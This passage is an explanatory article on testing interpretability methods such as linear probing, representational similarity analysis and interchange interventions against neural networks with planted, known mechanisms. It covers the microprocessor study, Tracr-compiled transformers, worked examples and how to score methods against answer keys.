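# Testing linear probing and representational similarity analysis on neural networks with a planted, known mechanism

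## What the test is and the two methods it examines

Linear probing and representational similarity analysis (RSA) use recordings of a network's internal activity to infer how the network computes. Neuroscientists apply them to brains, and AI researchers apply them to artificial neural networks. A linear probe is a simple statistical model that predicts a quantity from the activity, such as the direction an object on a screen is moving. RSA compares two systems by checking whether pairs of inputs that produce similar activity in one also produce similar activity in the other.

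Both methods return a number for almost any recording. For a brain, and for most trained networks, it is hard to tell whether that number reflects how the system works, because nobody has the right answer to compare it with. One way to test the methods is to apply them to a system people already understand, without using that knowledge, and compare the results with its known mechanism.

### A chip with a known design

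Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, made this comparison on the MOS 6502, the processor of early home computers such as the Apple I. The idea had appeared earlier as a thought experiment in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014), in which researchers fit an EEG cap to a motherboard and test a hundred computers that have been hit with hammers. Jonas and Kording could make the comparison in practice because engineers had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced its 3,510 transistors and built a simulator that gives the state of every transistor at every moment. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours" and counted each switch of a transistor from off to on as a spike.

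Computer architecture courses teach the right answer. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, and the decoded signals switch on modules such as the registers, which store bytes, or the arithmetic unit, which adds them. The adders consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. Jonas and Kording hoped the analyses would at least lead towards this kind of description.

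For a lesion study, they forced each transistor in turn to stay on and checked whether the system still drew the first frame of each of three games. For 1,565 transistors it made no difference, and for 1,560 no game started. Another 200 stopped two of the games, and 186 stopped exactly one (the published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors). The transistors in the last group carry out small generic functions, such as parts of an addition, and are not specific to Donkey Kong or Space Invaders, so the finding would probably not extend to a fourth game.

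Tuning curves were misleading in a similar way. Jonas and Kording plotted how often each transistor switched against the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, and a few transistors showed strong tuning. They knew from the chip's design that the five transistors they presented as examples were not directly related to pixel brightness. The tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game.

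Other analyses gave results that resembled published findings about brains. Clustering the transistors by their wiring produced several apparent types, although the chip has only one physical type. Activity averaged over regions of the chip showed region-specific rhythms, which in the chip are by-products of the computation. In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs hardly correlated, yet the joint activity was far from independent. Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past helps predict another's future, did rather better. It correctly linked the registers to the accumulator and the decoders to the status bits. But it also linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

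The result closest to linear probing came from a method that uses six components to summarise the activity of all the transistors. Jonas and Kording correlated these components with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some components followed the processor's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The analysis therefore found real variables of the chip in the activity of the whole population. It did not show what the chip does with them, and Jonas and Kording did not think it gave much insight into how the processor handles information.

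They give several reasons for the shortfall. Every game mixes many computations, so no result isolates a single one, and the simulation covered only the start of each game. The component analysis was linear and ignored hierarchy. They also lacked a hypothesis to test. If they had not already known about adders, nothing in the data would have led them to look for one.

The study bears only indirectly on probing and RSA. Jonas and Kording used neither a trained linear decoder nor RSA, and they judged each result against their own knowledge of the chip, without a score. They accept that a processor differs greatly from a brain, but point out that many of the differences (no randomness, few parts, one kind of element) should make the chip easier to analyse. Their lasting contribution is the recommendation that researchers check methods on complex systems with a known answer before trusting them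 on the brain.

### Artificial networks in place of the chip

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, took up the recommendation but changed the test subject to artificial neural networks. She argues that neuroscientists check whether their methods are mathematically sound and give interesting results, but seldom whether they lead to correct accounts of how a neural system works. She writes that high-dimensional systems are "easy to find stories in".

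In an artificial network, as in the simulated chip, a researcher can record every unit at once and change any activation or connection, so nobody can blame a puzzling result on input from an unrecorded brain region. Lindsay thinks networks suit the purpose better than a chip because they resemble brains in the ways that matter to the methods being tested. Their units sum weighted inputs from other units, much as simple models of neurons do, and they spread information over many units working in parallel. Networks trained to recognise objects also predict activity in the visual cortex of primates. On her account, networks need not work as the brain does, as long as their activity meets the assumptions built into each method. Most artificial networks are a poor test of methods that study random noise or oscillations, because they have neither.

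The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called 'neural systems understanding' explain the brain?* describes a case where this access helped. Lindsay's team found units in an image-recognition network that responded only to particular objects, as some neurons seem to. When the team traced the flow of information through the network, it found that these units had nothing to do with the network's overall ability to identify things. The brightness-tuned transistors are a close parallel, but researchers can run the decisive experiment on the network in an afternoon.

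Lindsay proposes grading each combination of method and network on four levels. At the first level, the analysis gives nothing interpretable. At the second it gives some intuition, at the third an insight definite enough to suggest an experiment, and at the fourth an insight that the experiment confirms. For example, a method might separate the activity of a digit-reading network into components for the digit and components for noise in the image. Removing the noise components should then improve the network's reading, and the method reaches the fourth level if it does. Her list of tools to test includes both RSA and trained decoders. She also asks researchers to fix the set of methods and networks in advance and to report every outcome, so that failures don't go unpublished.

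This was a plan for experiments. Lindsay and Bau developed it into *Testing methods of neural systems understanding* (2023), an article for the journal *Cognitive Systems Research*. The abstract, on Northeastern University's page for the article, keeps the central claim that neuroscience's tools badly need testing and that artificial networks would provide a way to do it. Lindsay preferred trained networks whose mechanism nobody knows yet, because knowing the answer can steer the analyst towards it. Planting a mechanism removes that safeguard but lets the analyst check a method's results against a known answer.

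### One small network

An artificial neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and usually passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The number that comes out is the unit's activation. The following network is small enough to work through by hand, and it leaves out the nonlinear function. It has three inputs (x₁, x₂, x₃), a middle layer of three units (a₁, a₂, a₃) and one output:

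- a₁ = x₁ + x₂
- a₂ = x₃
- a₃ = x₁ − x₂
- output = a₁ + a₂

A variable is any quantity that depends on the input, such as the sum S = x₁ + x₂ or the difference D = x₁ − x₂. The network's mechanism consists of the intermediate variables it computes, where it holds them, and how each affects the next and the output. Here the network computes S, holds it in a₁, and adds x₃ to it. The circuit is the subset of parts that carries out this computation, namely a₁, a₂ and their connections. The third unit is outside the circuit because its connection to the output has zero weight. S is therefore a used variable and D an unused one, although the middle layer holds both equally clearly.

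The same mechanism can have many implementations. A second network might have only two middle units, b₁ = S + x₃ and b₂ = S − x₃, and output b₁. This network also adds S and x₃, but neither middle unit holds S alone.

### The linear probe

A linear probe takes the activations of a layer as a vector a and computes

y = Wa + b,

where y is the predicted value of the variable, W a set of weights and b a constant. For a variable that takes numerical values, the analyst usually chooses W and b by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared errors over a set of training inputs. For a variable with two categories the usual choice is logistic regression, which turns Wa + b into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−(Wa + b)), and picks the W and b that make the true labels most probable. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. The analyst then scores the probe on inputs held out from its training,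 by the share of correct labels or the share of variance explained. If the score is high, the variable is decodable.

On the small network, W = (1, 0, 0) with b = 0 recovers S perfectly, and W = (0, 0, 1) recovers D perfectly. W = (½, 0, ½) recovers x₁, which no single unit in the middle layer holds.

Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method in language research, that such a score depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the network and the data used to train it. An accuracy of 87.8 per cent means little without knowing what a probe would achieve on a network with random weights, from which it can often decode a surprising amount. A further check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels, which it can get right only by memorising them, and subtract that score from the real one. The difference tends to be large for linear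 probes, which is one argument for keeping the probe simple.

None of these controls addresses what Belinkov calls a main limitation of probing. The probe learns from the network's activations after the network has learned its task, so a good score shows that the activations correlate with the variable, but not that the network uses it. In the small network, the probes for S and D both score perfectly, but only one of the two variables affects the output.

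### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists developed RSA because they wanted to compare brain recordings with computer models, and one species with another, but could not tell which model unit corresponds to which neuron. In *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini proposed comparing the distances between activity patterns instead of the patterns themselves. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) sets out the procedure. The analyst records the pattern of activity for each input, computes the distance between the patterns for every pair of inputs, and enters the distances in a table called the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). The analyst then correlates this RDM with one from another system or one derived from a hypothesis.

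Four inputs to the small network are enough to show this. When (x₁, x₂, x₃) is (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0), the middle layer's patterns are (1, 0, 1), (1, 0, −1), (3, 0, 1) and (3, 0, −1), respectively. The table below lists the six pairs of inputs. The first column of numbers gives the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between the patterns, and the other two give the distances expected if the layer held only S or only D.

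| Pair of inputs | Middle layer | Only S | Only D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 | 2.83 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 2.83 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The middle layer's column correlates at 0.5 with both the S column and the D column, so RSA gives no reason to prefer the used variable to the unused one. RSA gives no information about x₃, because x₃ is zero in all four inputs. Tripling the weights into a₃ changes no outputs, since nothing downstream uses a₃, but it raises the correlation with D to 0.998 and lowers the correlation with S to −0.44.

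Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe a popular distance for RSA, one minus the correlation between two patterns, which ignores the overall level of activity. They recommend comparing RDMs by rank correlation when there is no reason to expect a linear relation, and testing significance by shuffling the input labels. They also see RSA as complementary to decoding. A linear decoder shows that two classes of input are separable, but many different arrangements of the patterns are compatible with that result. The RDM describes the arrangement itself.

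Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a close relative that AI researchers often use. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing layers and networks. Let X and Y hold the activations of two systems, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, after subtracting each column's mean. Linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

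where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. For the four inputs above, the middle layer scores 0.71 against S alone and 0.71 against D alone. After the tripling the scores are 0.11 and 0.99. These differ from the RSA figures for the same patterns, as the two methods usually do in practice, but Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, showed that they become largely equivalent once RSA includes a step of mean-centering.

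CKA doesn't change when the activation space is rotated or rescaled uniformly, but it does change when some directions are stretched more than others. Kornblith and colleagues chose it partly for that reason. They prove that an index unaffected by any invertible linear transformation cannot tell representations apart when there are at least as many units as inputs and the activation patterns are linearly independent. They also observe that networks trained from different random starting points tend to agree on their largest directions of variation, so scale carries information. This is a good reason to use CKA to compare networks, but weaker support for using it to find a mechanism, because a network may not use the directions in which its activations vary most. A least-squares probe makes the same predictions even if one direction is stretched, for example by tripling its scale.

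### Changing the activations

Testing whether a network uses a variable requires changing that variable inside the network and observing the output. An interchange intervention does this by running the network on one input while replacing an activation with its value from a second input. For example, the input (1, 2, 3) has S = 3 and output 6, while (4, 1, 0) has S = 5 and output 5. When the network runs on the first input with a₁ taken from the second, the mechanism predicts an output of 5 + 3 = 8, which is what the network gives. Replacing a₃ in the same way changes it from −1 to 3 but leaves the output at 6. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps, over many pairs of inputs, after which the network gives the output that the mechanism predicts.

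In the second network, where b₁ = S + x₃ and b₂ = S − x₃, this procedure fails if one swaps single units. Replacing b₁ transfers x₃ along with S, so the output is 5 where the mechanism predicts 8. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead learns a rotation of the activation space and swaps values along the rotated directions. It picks the rotation that makes the outputs after the swaps match the mechanism's predictions as often as possible. Here it could find the direction in which b₁ and b₂ increase equally, which carries S alone.

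### Plant, hide, analyse, score

An experimenter plants a mechanism in a network, either by writing the weights or by training the network towards it, and uses interventions to confirm that the network works that way. An analyst then receives the inputs and the activations but isn't told what the mechanism is. The experimenter withholds it because both methods depend heavily on the analyst's choices. The analyst must choose a variable to probe for, or a hypothesis or second system to compare with in RSA, and an analyst who knows the mechanism will tend to try the right candidates first.

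The analyst runs the methods and commits to an answer about which variables the network computes, where it stores them and what each one affects. The experimenter then checks that answer against the planted mechanism. An analyst who took decodability as evidence of use would report that the small network uses both S and D, and would be wrong about one of them. If nobody had designed the network, the two probes would still score perfectly, but there would be no known mechanism to check the answer against.

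## Deciding in advance what counts as recovering the mechanism

Before the analyst starts, the experimenter has to write down which answers will count as correct. Suppose the analyst reports that a probe found S in the small network. This could mean that the activations contain S, that the network computes its output from S, or that one particular unit holds S. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, so the experimenter has to write down the correct answer for each one separately.

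### Four claims and their answer keys

The table lists four claims an analyst might make, with the correct answers for the middle layer of the small network whose output is a₁ + a₂.

| Claim | What the answer key contains | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| The variable is present in the activations | The variables that a linear function can compute from each layer | S, D and all three inputs are present |
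| The network uses the variable | The used and unused variables, as interventions confirm them | It uses S and x₃ but not D |
| The network holds the variable at this place | The layer, and the unit or direction within it | S in a₁, x₃ in a₂, D in a₃ |
| Two networks share a mechanism | Pairs of networks marked "same" or "different" | Same as the network with b₁ and b₂ |

The first key specifies a linear function because a property's presence in the activations means little without some such limit. If every input produces a different activation pattern, a flexible enough function can compute any property of the input from the activations. The third key needs a tolerance because identifying the right layer is much easier than identifying the right direction. The fourth key has to state which differences between networks are allowed. Here, two networks share a mechanism if they compute the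 same variables with the same effects, even if they represent those variables in different directions.

A probe can support the first claim. It can also narrow down the third, because it can rule out layers that do not hold S in linear form. But if several layers pass the same variable along, the probe will succeed on all of them. The probe's weights are also a poor guide to the exact location. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, give the example of two recording channels, one with signal and noise and the other with only the same noise. The best linear decoder subtracts the second channel from the first, so it gives a large weight to a channel with no information about the variable. On its own, a probe cannot support the second or fourth claim, because two networks may both contain S when only one uses it.

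RSA can also provide evidence of presence, if the variable has a large enough effect on the distances between patterns. It looks better suited to the fourth claim, since it compares whole systems, but it can give a high score to networks with different mechanisms and a low score to networks with the same one. If we change only the small network's output, to a₂ + a₃, it uses D instead of S, but its middle layer stays the same, so its RDM correlates perfectly with the original's. The network with b₁ and b₂ has the original's mechanism, but on the four inputs used earlier its RDM correlates with the original's at only 0.5. The score supports only a claim about the arrangement of the patterns. The planted networks can help test whether networks with similar arrangements tend to share a mechanism.

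### From decodable to used

Neuroscientists have argued for years about the claim that being able to decode information from neural activity is strong evidence that the activity represents that information. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this claim the decoder's dictum. By a representation they mean an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because it carries that information. This is close to a variable that a network uses.

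They set out the best case for the dictum before rejecting it. If a brain stores information in patterns of activity, some part of it must be able to read those patterns. On many accounts, neurons read them by taking a weighted sum of their inputs, as a linear classifier does. So if a linear classifier can decode the information, a neuron further along apparently could too, and the information is in a format the brain can use. This is also why many researchers distrust nonlinear classifiers, which may extract information that the brain can't access.

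Ritchie and colleagues reject the last step. The brain may well compute weighted sums, but nothing ensures that it computes the one the classifier found. They call linear classifiers "informationally greedy" because a classifier uses any difference that separates the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it.

Their main evidence comes from well-understood parts of the visual system. Most cells in region MT respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in the primary visual cortex, V1. Yet in a brain-scanning study by Seymour and colleagues, a classifier decoded motion direction with 86 per cent accuracy from V1 and only 65 per cent from MT. Ranking the two regions by decodability would put them in the wrong order. Decoding can also miss an important variable. Dubois and colleagues could not decode face identity from scans of certain face-processing areas in macaques,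 although single-neuron recordings show that these areas represent identity strongly.

Linking the decoded information to behaviour helps, but Ritchie and colleagues think a simple correlation is not enough. A region may carry information that correlates with what the brain uses without being the source of it. They would rather researchers used a psychological model to predict behaviour from the structure of the activity. For example, people respond faster to objects whose activity patterns lie further from the classifier's boundary. They see RSA as useful here because it describes that structure.

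Kriegeskorte and Douglas give the strongest defence of decoding, and their claim is more modest than the dictum. They point out that researchers test decoders on data held out from training. Wrong assumptions about the data usually make a decoder less accurate on this test, so the typical error is to miss information that is there. They also argue that a linearly decodable variable is in a format that a single neuron with enough of the right inputs could read out.

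How much a decoding result shows depends on the test inputs. A decoder that tells one photograph of a cat from one of a dog would work even on activity from the retina. If a decoder trained on some cat and dog photographs can also classify new ones, that is much better evidence that a brain region separates the two categories. Such results can count for or against a theory of what a region does, though Kriegeskorte and Douglas call this a weak constraint. They write that decoding reveals "the products, not the process" of the brain's computation, and they agree that a representation has to affect later processing and behaviour.

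The two papers therefore agree more than their emphasis suggests. Some of the evidence against the dictum also depends on the limits of brain scanners, which average over many neurons. The surprising result for motion in V1, for instance, may come from a bias in how the region responds to different directions. Recording every unit of an artificial network avoids the averaging, but it doesn't answer the main objection, that a probe can succeed on a variable the network doesn't use, such as D in the small network. How strongly a successful probe supports the claim that a variable is used depends on how much more often probes succeed on used variables than on unused ones. An experimenter can measure both rates in a set of planted networks, but not in a brain.

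### Unused variables and networks without a mechanism

If an experimenter plants only variables that the network uses, the test can reveal missed variables but not false alarms, and a method that labeled every variable as used would get a perfect score. The experimenter therefore also needs to plant unused variables that are about as easy to decode as the used ones. If they were harder to decode, a probe could separate the two groups by accuracy alone and would seem to detect use. The two groups should also be independent across the test inputs, or a probe for an unused variable might succeed by picking up a used one.

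In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) scored circuits in this two-sided way. Their algorithm, ACDC, removes the connections in a network that make little difference to its output. They compared the remaining connections with circuits that other researchers had described, and counted both the correct connections ACDC found and the wrong ones it included. A planted mechanism is a more reliable standard for this comparison than the language-model circuits, which people had worked out by hand. Conmy and colleagues warn that those descriptions probably contain unnecessary connections and omit important ones.

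The results for ACDC also show why the analyst should fix a method's settings in advance. On two small networks that implement known programs, ACDC found the circuit perfectly when it replaced the removed activations with zeros, but did poorly when it replaced them with activations from other inputs. On a model that completes Python documentation, zeros gave far worse results than activations from other inputs. An analyst who already knew the correct circuit could pick the better setting each time.

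Another kind of control uses data with no mechanism to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found activity that predicted the photographs' emotional content, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. The 2025 paper runs a similar test on BERT, a language model, after randomizing its weights. A simple probe trained on the activations for 300 sentences from film reviews still predicted, to some extent, whether a review was positive.

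The probe on random BERT may have found information that is really there, since random weights do not erase the input. If the middle layer of the small network had random weights, its three units would almost always be different mixtures of the three inputs, and probes would still recover S and D exactly. A good score on an untrained network is therefore compatible with the variable being present, but it does rule out using the score as evidence that training produced a mechanism for computing that variable.

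Belinkov discusses two baselines, untrained networks and shuffled labels. An experimenter can also use networks that are closer to the trained one. A network with permuted weights keeps some statistics of the trained one but loses its function. Conmy and colleagues built such networks and found that two rival algorithms could still find apparent circuits in them in some settings. Testing a partly trained network shows whether the result appears before the network has learned the task.

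These controls can take little compute. According to the 2025 paper, 20 random versions are enough for a significance test at the usual 5 per cent level, because the smallest p-value they allow is 1/21.

### Rejecting every null control is not enough

In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Wu (October 2026) measured how often tests accept candidates that should fail. One experiment concerned the claim that one language model's activations correspond to another's. Wu used three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, and paired a layer of a smaller model with a layer of a larger one in four configurations. For each pair, Wu fitted a linear map from the smaller model's activations to the larger one's.

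A map passed the first test if it explained more than half of the variance on held-out text, or if the CKA between the two layers was above 0.5. The second test was an intervention in which Wu changed the activations at one position in the smaller model, used the map to make the corresponding change in the larger one, and compared how the two models' outputs shifted. The map passed if the median correlation between the shifts was above 0.2.

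Both tests accepted the genuine map in all four configurations. Wu then tried five null versions in each:

| Null version | Accepted by variance or CKA | Accepted by intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Pairings between the two models shuffled | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Genuine map followed by a random rotation | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Random target activations with matching covariance | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Map fitted on disjoint text | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
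| Larger model with random weights | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The first test accepted 12 of the 20 nulls, and the intervention test rejected all of them. All 12 passed on CKA, but only two would have passed on explained variance. With the random rotation, the median explained variance fell from 0.82 to −0.96, while CKA stayed at 0.61. CKA compares the two sets of activations and does not depend on the proposed map, so more data would not have helped. The experiment shows that the intervention test can distinguish a fitted map from deliberately broken ones, but it had no planted answer, so nobody knows independently whether the Pythia models share a mechanism.

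In another experiment, a test rejected all 16 nulls but still accepted many claims that later failed. Wu trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations as a large set of features with only a few active at a time. The test accepted a link between a feature and a token (a word or word fragment) if the token was more than four times as common after the feature became active as it was in general. Wu then removed each accepted feature's contribution from the model to see whether this damaged predictions of the linked token more than other predictions. Of the 405 features that Wu could evaluate, 45 per cent passed, compared with 0.5 per cent of control features, which had similar activity but were linked to other tokens.

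The links carried information about what the features do, but more than half of the links were not supported when Wu removed the features. Some of those failures may be due to the intervention. When Wu activated the features instead, 65 per cent had the expected effect, and 70 per cent had it under at least one of the two interventions.

Rejecting a null rules out only one kind of error. Wu chose the 16 nulls, and they were easy to reject, since none scored above 1.2 against a threshold of 4. A harder set would be more convincing, but it would still show only that the accepted features differ from empty candidates. Similarly, a probe for a variable the network doesn't use will beat both shuffled labels and an untrained network if training has made that variable easy to decode. A fair test therefore needs planted unused variables as well as null controls.

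### Scoring the answers

In a hypothetical test, an experimenter builds 20 networks and plants three used and three unused variables in each. The analyst trains a probe for each variable and flags the variable as used if the probe's accuracy exceeds a threshold chosen beforehand.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used variables | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Unused variables | 42 | 18 | 60 |
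| All variables | 99 | 21 | 120 |

Sensitivity is the share of used variables that the analyst flags, 57/60 or 95 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of unused variables that the analyst flags, 42/60 or 70 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged variables that are used, 57/99 or 58 per cent.

The high sensitivity is less impressive when compared with random guessing. Petersen (2025), in *Are You Doing Better Than Random Guessing?*, proposes guessing as a common baseline for causal discovery algorithms, which try to infer causes and effects from data. An analyst who flagged 99 of the 120 variables at random would be right about half the time, so 58 per cent is a small improvement.

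The precision also depends on the experimenter's choice to plant equal numbers of used and unused variables. An analyst studying an ordinary network can probe for hundreds of variables, most of which the network may not use. If p is the share of candidates that the network uses, then

precision = (p × sensitivity) / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-positive rate).

Suppose only one candidate in ten is used and the two rates stay the same. Out of 1,000 candidates, the analyst would flag 95 of the 100 used variables and 630 of the 900 unused ones. Only 95 of the 725 flags would be correct, a precision of 13 per cent. To raise precision to 50 per cent, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 70 per cent to about 11 per cent.

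We can also use these figures to judge the decoder's dictum. In the example, a used variable is about 1.4 times as likely as an unused one to be flagged (95/70). Decodability would then be only weak evidence of use, and the dictum is sound only if it is strong evidence.

### Why the network is the unit of replication

The probe's errors on variables in the same network may be correlated, because those variables share the network's random starting weights, training data and architecture. The 120 variables in the example are therefore not 120 independent tests. In the extreme case, the 42 false positives could all come from 14 networks in which the analyst flagged all three unused variables, with none from the other six networks. The experimenter would then have only 20 independent results on unused variables, one per network.

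This changes how precisely the experiment measures the false-positive rate. An approximate 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 58 to 82 per cent with 60 independent variables, but it runs from 50 to 90 per cent with 20 independent networks. The experimenter can allow for the dependence by calculating the rates for each network and resampling whole networks to get the interval. Probing more variables, or running more inputs through the same networks, cannot make up for having few networks.

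Neuroscientists face the same problem with people. Kriegeskorte and Douglas explain that accurate predictions for new stimuli within one person's brain do not show that the result holds for the population. To generalize to the population, researchers have to treat variation between people as a source of uncertainty. For planted networks, the population depends on what the experimenter varies. Twenty networks that differ only in their random starting weights can show how reliably a method recovers one mechanism in one architecture. Testing whether it recovers other mechanisms requires planting those too.

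## Building a network whose mechanism is known

To get a network with a known mechanism, an experimenter can write its weights, train it towards a mechanism chosen beforehand, or train it normally on a task that it can only solve by computing certain variables. Writing the weights gives the most complete knowledge of the mechanism, but the resulting network looks very different from a normally trained one. Normal training avoids that problem but leaves most of the mechanism unknown. Much of this work uses transformers, the kind of network behind current language models.

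### How RASP describes a transformer

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens and keeps a vector for each position; these vectors are called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its result to it, so later layers can use what earlier ones added. Attention layers move information between positions. Each has one or more attention heads, and each head gives every position a weighted average of information from the positions it attends to. Feed-forward layers work on each position separately.

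Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, built a small programming language, RASP, around these two kinds of layer. Every variable in RASP is a sequence with one value per position. A program starts with the tokens and their indices (0, 1, 2 and so on) and can make new sequences in two ways:

- An elementwise operation applies a function at each position, for instance doubling a number or checking whether a token is "x". This corresponds to a feed-forward layer.
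- A select operation compares every position with every other and marks the pairs that meet a condition. An aggregate operation then averages a sequence over the marked positions. Together they correspond to an attention head.

To reverse the word "hey", for example, a program makes each position select its mirror position and then aggregates the tokens, which gives "yeh". Like a transformer, RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, and each select decision can depend on only two positions. Because of these limits, a programmer can work out from a RASP program how many layers and heads are enough to run it.

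### Compiling a program into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, wrote a compiler that turns a RASP program into the weights of a working transformer, with no training at all. Their main example computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

- is_x = (tokens == "x")
- prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
- frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)

Tracr first draws a graph of the program's operations and works out which values each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and maximum input length are finite. It then turns each elementwise operation into a feed-forward block and each select-aggregate pair into an attention head, and assigns these components to layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on. Every variable gets its own subspace of the residual stream, orthogonal to all the others, and keeps it through the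 whole network. Finally, Tracr fills in the weight matrices.

A numerical variable takes up one dimension of the residual stream, and its value is the activation there. A categorical variable takes up one dimension for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the rest. The compiled network for the fraction program has 14 dimensions. Twelve of them hold the input (the token, its position and a constant), one holds is_x and one holds frac_prevs.

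On the input "x a x", the network works as follows:

| Position | Token | is_x, written by the first feed-forward layer | Positions the head selects | frac_prevs, written by the second attention layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | a | 0 | 1, 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | x | 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 2/3 |

The network has two other layers that do nothing, because Tracr's transformers always start with an attention layer and end with a feed-forward layer, and this program doesn't need either of these two. The output is the final value of the frac_prevs dimension.

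An attention head normally produces a smooth spread of weights, so Tracr sets the head's scores to make it take a plain average. A head scores each position and turns the scores into weights by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. Tracr gives selected positions a score of 100 and the others 0, which makes the weight on an unselected position smaller by a factor of e¹⁰⁰. At the third position, the three selected positions each get a weight of almost exactly 1/3, and the average is (1 + 0 + 1)/3. Tracr also adds a special token at the start of every sequence, which a head can attend to when it selects nothing else.

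The experimenter now knows which dimension holds each variable and which layer writes it, and can predict the result of any intervention. For example, replacing is_x at the first position with its value from an input that starts with "a" should change the output from 1, 1/2, 2/3 to 0, 0, 1/3.

Even this simple network is a useful test for a probe. One input dimension is 1 whenever the token is "x", so it holds the same information as is_x before the network has computed anything. After the first feed-forward layer, the residual stream contains two copies of this variable: the input dimension, which no later layer reads, and is_x, which the network uses. A probe trained on the whole residual stream would succeed at every layer but could not show which copy the network uses.

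The input also dominates the distances that RSA relies on. Two positions with different tokens and different indices have a squared distance of 4 in the input dimensions, while is_x and frac_prevs can each add at most 1. Anyone testing RSA on compiled networks should therefore decide how large each variable's activations will be, since the program doesn't specify this.

### Making compiled networks less tidy

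Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled networks a minimum bar for a method, not a full validation. Each variable lines up with its own dimensions, so anyone can read the mechanism directly from the activations. Rotating the residual stream would hide this alignment without affecting a least-squares probe or an RDM based on Euclidean distances. Other differences from trained language models are harder to remove. RASP's select operation either marks a position or doesn't, whereas real attention can be graded, and RASP programs produce definite outputs rather than next-token probabilities.

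Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by squeezing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They kept the compiled weights fixed and trained a single matrix that translates between the full stream and the smaller one, so that the compressed network would match the original's final output and its output at every layer. The fraction network worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. It mostly kept separate dimensions for the variables it needed and dropped the unneeded ones for the letters a, b and c.

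After compression, a compiled network that sorts numbers still sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction. The difference arose from how the networks stored each number's target position. The original had a separate dimension for each possible position, while the compressed network seems to have stored the position as a single number. Because compression had changed the implementation, the compiler's labels no longer described it exactly. An experimenter who trains a compiled network to make it more realistic therefore has to check the mechanism again afterwards.

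Variables can share dimensions in a network with hand-written weights. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes how a single layer can compute the logical AND of many pairs of features using fewer neurons than pairs, as long as only a few features are active at a time. Many researchers think trained networks pack features together in a similar way, so such a network would be a harder test for a probe than one built with Tracr.

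### Many programs, and pairs of programs

Testing a method on many mechanisms requires many programs, and writing them in RASP is slow. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) published 121 RASP programs with their compiled transformers in *TracrBench*. They asked GPT-4 for a program for each task, kept the 49 that were correct and wrote the others by hand. Each program had to compile and run, pass Tracr's validator, and give the right output on 1,000 test inputs, both as a program and as a transformer. Most programs have between 3 and 10 RASP functions, and the longest has 43. The largest transformers have 2.7 million parameters.

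Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend TracrBench for testing methods but not for developing them, because compiled weights are much sparser than trained ones. They argue that a method that can interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones, so a failure on TracrBench would count against it. Lindner and colleagues are less sure, noting that a method might rely on features of real networks that compiled networks lack. This seems a real possibility for RSA, which may fail on a compiled network only because the compiler set an unfavourable scale.

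Compiled programs are especially useful for testing whether a method can tell two mechanisms apart. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) uses two programs that compute the same outputs in different ways, one of which detects the letter pair "ab" with a single joint rule. Their outputs match at all 98 positions in the 30 sequences of up to four letters from the alphabet {a, b}. A method that tells the two networks apart on those sequences must therefore be detecting a difference in how they work.

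### Training a network towards a mechanism

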